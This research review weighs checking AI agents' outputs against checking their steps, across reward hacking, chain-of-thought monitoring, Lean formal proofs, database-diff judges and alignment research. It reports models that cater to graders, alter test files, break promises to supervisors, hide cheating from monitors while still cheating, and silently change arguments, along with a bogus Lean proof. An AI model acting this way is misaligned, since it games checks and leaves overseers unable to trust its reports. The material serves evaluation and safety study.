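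Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so better absorption of documents doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

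They then used documents about honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
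| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the documents made it dishonest. The documents did make it honest when they said the grader rewarded honesty. In both conditions, they said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late version mostly did what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

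Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen models' tendency to adapt their work to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any accepted solution, and both learned to alter the test files. The one based on gpt-oss-120b changed its coding style to suit the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned altering tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to alter them.

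The main finding comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have had side effects that the team didn't measure. More fundamentally, no version of o3 trained on step rewards was available for comparison. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause, but rewarding steps also trains a model to satisfy a grader.

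### What happens when developers penalize the reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal that it is trying to satisfy its grader instead of doing the task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that an AI monitor caught more reward hacking when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. The model often stated that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalized such statements, the model learned to stop making them but continued to cheat. A developer who counts only the cheating that a model admits to could therefore think the penalty works much better than it does.

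These findings are consistent with the success of step labels in mathematics, because written steps play a different role there. The steps in a math solution are part of the work, so correcting the discount improves the solution. But a statement such as "I'll skip the failing test" is evidence about the work, and a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the statement out, whether or not it still skips the test.

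Even without a penalty, a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal interest in the grader, early and late versions of o3 openly reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, not its text, found signs that the model was thinking about grading in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned it.

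### When the reward contradicts the instructions

A flawed outcome reward can make the reasoning less informative even if nobody grades the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with three open models and three tasks. They trained one copy of each model on a correct reward and another on a reward that conflicted with the task:

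| Task | What the model should do | What the flawed reward favored | Runs that followed the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Give equal scores to two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93% to 100% |
| Coding | Pass every test | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 59% to 67% |

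Copies trained on the correct reward did these things in 5% of runs on average. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning but not the output, and flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model had followed the flawed reward. In the writing task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the length limit, while the answers could be three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained a useful clue, such as a long list of topics to cover.

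The writing task also shows that a monitor can miss obvious problems by ignoring the output, since anyone could have caught the overlong answers by counting the words. These rewards were also unusually perverse, because a real coding reward might fail to penalize a bug but would rarely require one. To test a milder conflict, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions. The reasoning became less revealing for two models and more revealing for the third, so the problem can occur without a direct contradiction.

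The researchers also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the reward. An AI model compared high- and low-scoring outputs from the first training run and described what the reward seemed to favor. The researchers then trained the original model again, adding this description to half of its attempts, so that it learned to mention the reward in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but its false alarms about models trained on the correct reward also increased, especially in the judging task.

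The retrained models still followed the flawed reward in 79% of runs, down from 87%, so retraining mostly exposed the behavior rather than stopping it. The descriptions may be more useful to developers than the retraining. One read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who saw that could correct the reward before training the model again.

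## For which tasks is checking the output enough?

Checking the output is enough when the output contains everything that matters and a reliable check covers all of it. Computer-checked proofs come closest. Tasks that change records in a database come next, although the database doesn't show what the agent told a customer or which private files it read. Some research has no reliable check on the output, and reading the steps helps only partly.

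### The case for judging by results

Users want results, and good steps often don't produce them. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Microsoft models that operate websites. On one benchmark, the largest model took the right intermediate steps in 72.9% of tasks but reached the right end state in only 40.2%. Judging it by the first score alone would far overstate how often it finishes the work.

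Rules about steps can also lead evaluators to reject good work. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the team had to depart from the published proof. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), says the team found a problem in a published argument and took another route. An evaluator who insisted on the published steps would have rejected the sound argument in favor of the faulty one.

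A messy process can also produce an excellent result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how the company's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Early on, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Their failed attempts make up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, but that does not make the theorem less certain.

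Checking steps also takes a lot of effort and can backfire. Reviewers can raise false alarms about sound work, and a model penalized for its written reasoning can learn to hide its shortcuts. If a check on the result is thorough enough, there is little reason to check the steps too.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the basic rules of logic, in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved. The result of this check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how many failed attempts came first.

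Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales estimates that one, for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Their proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of the theorem in 1993, reviewers worked for two months before one of them found a critical gap, which Wiles then needed a year to repair. Nobody could review 13 million lines that way, but nobody has to, because a computer can check a formal proof.

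A proof can be invalid even when Lean shows it as correct, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that appeared in Lean with the usual check marks. It exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. When the operation was used to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This implies that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. A standard command that lists a proof's axioms exposed the trick, because the list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

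Listing the axioms would not expose a bug in the kernel itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false proof, but only in a week-old version that had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

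People disagree about how much protection a second checker gives. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialized AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This doesn't fully rebut Paulson, because the mistakes came from a deliberate hunt for bugs, but it does show that the two programs have different weaknesses. Running a second checker also takes little extra effort. The release note for the fix, in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), recommends using the latest version of nanoda when a proof might be malicious.

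### What a person still has to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be zero. The statement is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so it has no valid proof and the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents that are both above 2 and below 2, it would cover none, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

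The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check. It is short, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. According to the Xena post, it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

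Buzzard thinks the existence of the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable if the worry is that a definition leaves out a group, because the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that is too broad would make it easier to prove that every group is on the list, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in which 290 results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

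AI can help compare formal statements with their originals. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid code for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the judges' 67 rejections of valid translations. Feedback from Lean was the main reason the agent produced more valid code, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional valid translations as unfaithful. An agent that revises a statement until Lean accepts it can change what the statement means, much as a coding agent can end up fitting its code to the visible tests instead of the task.

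Newer models make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only four. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, and the translated statements came from textbooks, so they were far simpler than 5,600 lines of definitions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) recommends several checks with different weaknesses, such as having an agent translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing any comments, and looking for assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

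A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The argument factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who took this as a check of the written argument would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

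The same researchers compared OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the Lean code released alongside it. In one lemma, the paper's bound requires four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version requires five. Bastounis and colleagues say the code doesn't settle whether the paper is correct, but they don't claim that it is wrong. The code is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but anyone who wants to build on the paper's methods still has to check the paper.

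Even a correct proof of the official statement can disappoint. OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down when a specially designed external force acts on the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official prize problem allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. Three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. No check of the proof could have revealed this mismatch between the official question and what people hoped to learn from it.

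### Proofs about software

Developers can also prove that a program meets its specification. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied AI provers to cryptographic code already in production. A proof gives much stronger assurance than even held-out tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody chose.

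A human still needs to read the specification. For a compression program, an obvious requirement is that decompressing a file gives back the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would meet this requirement but save no space. When the production code is in another language, as in the work by Klaus and colleagues, the proof also relies on an accurate translation of that code into Lean.

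### Comparing the records before and after

Most office work has no formal specification, but much of it leaves a complete record of what changed. Awadallah and colleagues use such records to select training examples for Fara-1.5. They built six replicas of common kinds of website, including email and a calendar, and control the database behind each one. Their software copies the database before and after a run and lists every row that differs. An AI judge then decides whether the run made the change the user asked for and no others.

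Suppose a user wants to move Thursday's client meeting from 2 PM to 3 PM. The table shows what the comparison would catch, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and the database doesn't record who read what.

| What the agent did | What changed in the database | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the meeting by an unusual route | The meeting's time | Rightly approved |
| Moved the wrong meeting | Another meeting's time | Rightly rejected |
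| Moved the meeting and deleted a dentist appointment | The meeting's time and a missing appointment | Rightly rejected |
| Moved the meeting but told the user it was now at 4 PM | The meeting's time | Wrongly approved |
| Read a colleague's private calendar, then moved the meeting | The meeting's time | Wrongly approved |
| Moved the meeting after promising to ask first | The meeting's time | Wrongly approved |

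The words "and nothing else" matter because a script that checked only the meeting's time would pass the run with the deleted appointment. The comparison also leaves the agent free to choose its own steps.

Awadallah and colleagues report that this judge makes fewer labeling errors than the Universal Verifier, which scores runs step by step. This favors judging outputs, since a few changed rows are probably easier to assess than dozens of screenshots. But the method works only where the evaluator can see the database, which live websites don't allow. Live websites supplied 60% of the training data for Fara-1.5, while the replicas supplied about 13%.

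The team also uses two more judges besides the one that makes the comparison. One rejects runs with too many wasted steps. The other checks whether the agent stopped to ask when it lacked information or permission for an irreversible action, such as a purchase. A model trained on these runs would otherwise copy the agent's bad habits along with its correct results.

Some tasks change nothing, such as finding a date in an old email. For these, the software compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance, which shows whether the answer is right but not where it came from. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of asking whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes because of a report dated March 12. Even if yes is correct, the agent has used evidence that Morgan couldn't have seen by March 5.

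Flynt's remedy is to check the log against a few boundaries: which records the agent may use, up to what date, and where it must look before claiming that something doesn't exist. The agent can take any route within those boundaries, which avoids much of the trouble with step-level rules, including the trivial violations that inflate some counts of corrupt success. In one case, two AI judges scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although according to the log the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. The evidence so far consists of case studies by the tool's designer, and the method requires someone to set the boundaries correctly.

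### Research that nobody can check reliably

For some work, even experts with plenty of time can't tell whether the output is right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under one popular plan, AI agents would do more and more of this research and help judge whether the next generation of agents is safe to deploy. The paper argues that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

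Their argument rests on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The second condition is necessary because people can reliably recognize a bus in a photo without being able to define one. One task that meets both conditions is judging how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a future system's behavior when the stakes are high. Nobody can safely check that judgment by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster.

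Another such task is combining evidence from studies that share assumptions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If ten tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.02\%$$

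Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass every one. The answer rises roughly 100-fold, to about 2.5%. Each test result is still accurate, so a reviewer who checked the results one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible "aether", but a mistaken safety assessment might be discovered only after a dangerous system is in use.

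One reply is that models trained on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also become good at uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues associate this view with a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Models have already become good at writing, for example, which also lacks a clear standard. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly, and success there is little evidence that models will become good at tasks people judge badly.

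Other researchers propose breaking a hard judgment into easier ones, such as by having two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute narrows to a point a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they object that some parts will remain matters of judgment, and that existing methods can't properly recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked.

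Bowkis and colleagues' argument also has to account for the flaws in human research, which is the alternative to AI research. They give plausible reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones, but no measurement that compares the two. It is also easier to test how well reviewers catch errors in AI research, because an agent can be told to hide errors in a set of papers and the ones reviewers miss can be counted. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

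A log of the steps can reveal an abandoned experiment or an invented dataset, but not whether an honesty test predicts what a model will do after deployment. Most research is less of a problem, because other people can repeat an experiment before much depends on the result.

The table lists the checks that would be enough for each kind of task when mistakes are serious. For a rough draft that its user will rewrite anyway, a quick look at the output is enough.

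| Kind of task | Is checking the output enough? | Checks that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | Yes | Kernel and an up-to-date second checker, list of axioms, human reading of the statement and definitions |
| Program with a proof of correctness | Yes, for whatever the specification covers | The same, plus a check of any translation between languages |
| Program with tests only | Only for low-stakes use | Held-out tests that combine features, plus code review |
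| Changing records, with no rules about permission or privacy | Yes | Comparison of the database before and after |
| Changing records on a customer's behalf | No | The same comparison, plus a log check of consent, access and statements to the customer |
| Looking up a fact | Yes, if any source is allowed | Reference answer, plus a log check of sources where access is restricted |
| Reviewing a large set of files | No | Log of what the agent opened, plus planted defects to test how well it read |
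| Research that others can soon repeat | Not at first | Logs and code, then independent replication |
| Safety assessment of a more capable AI system | No | None known |
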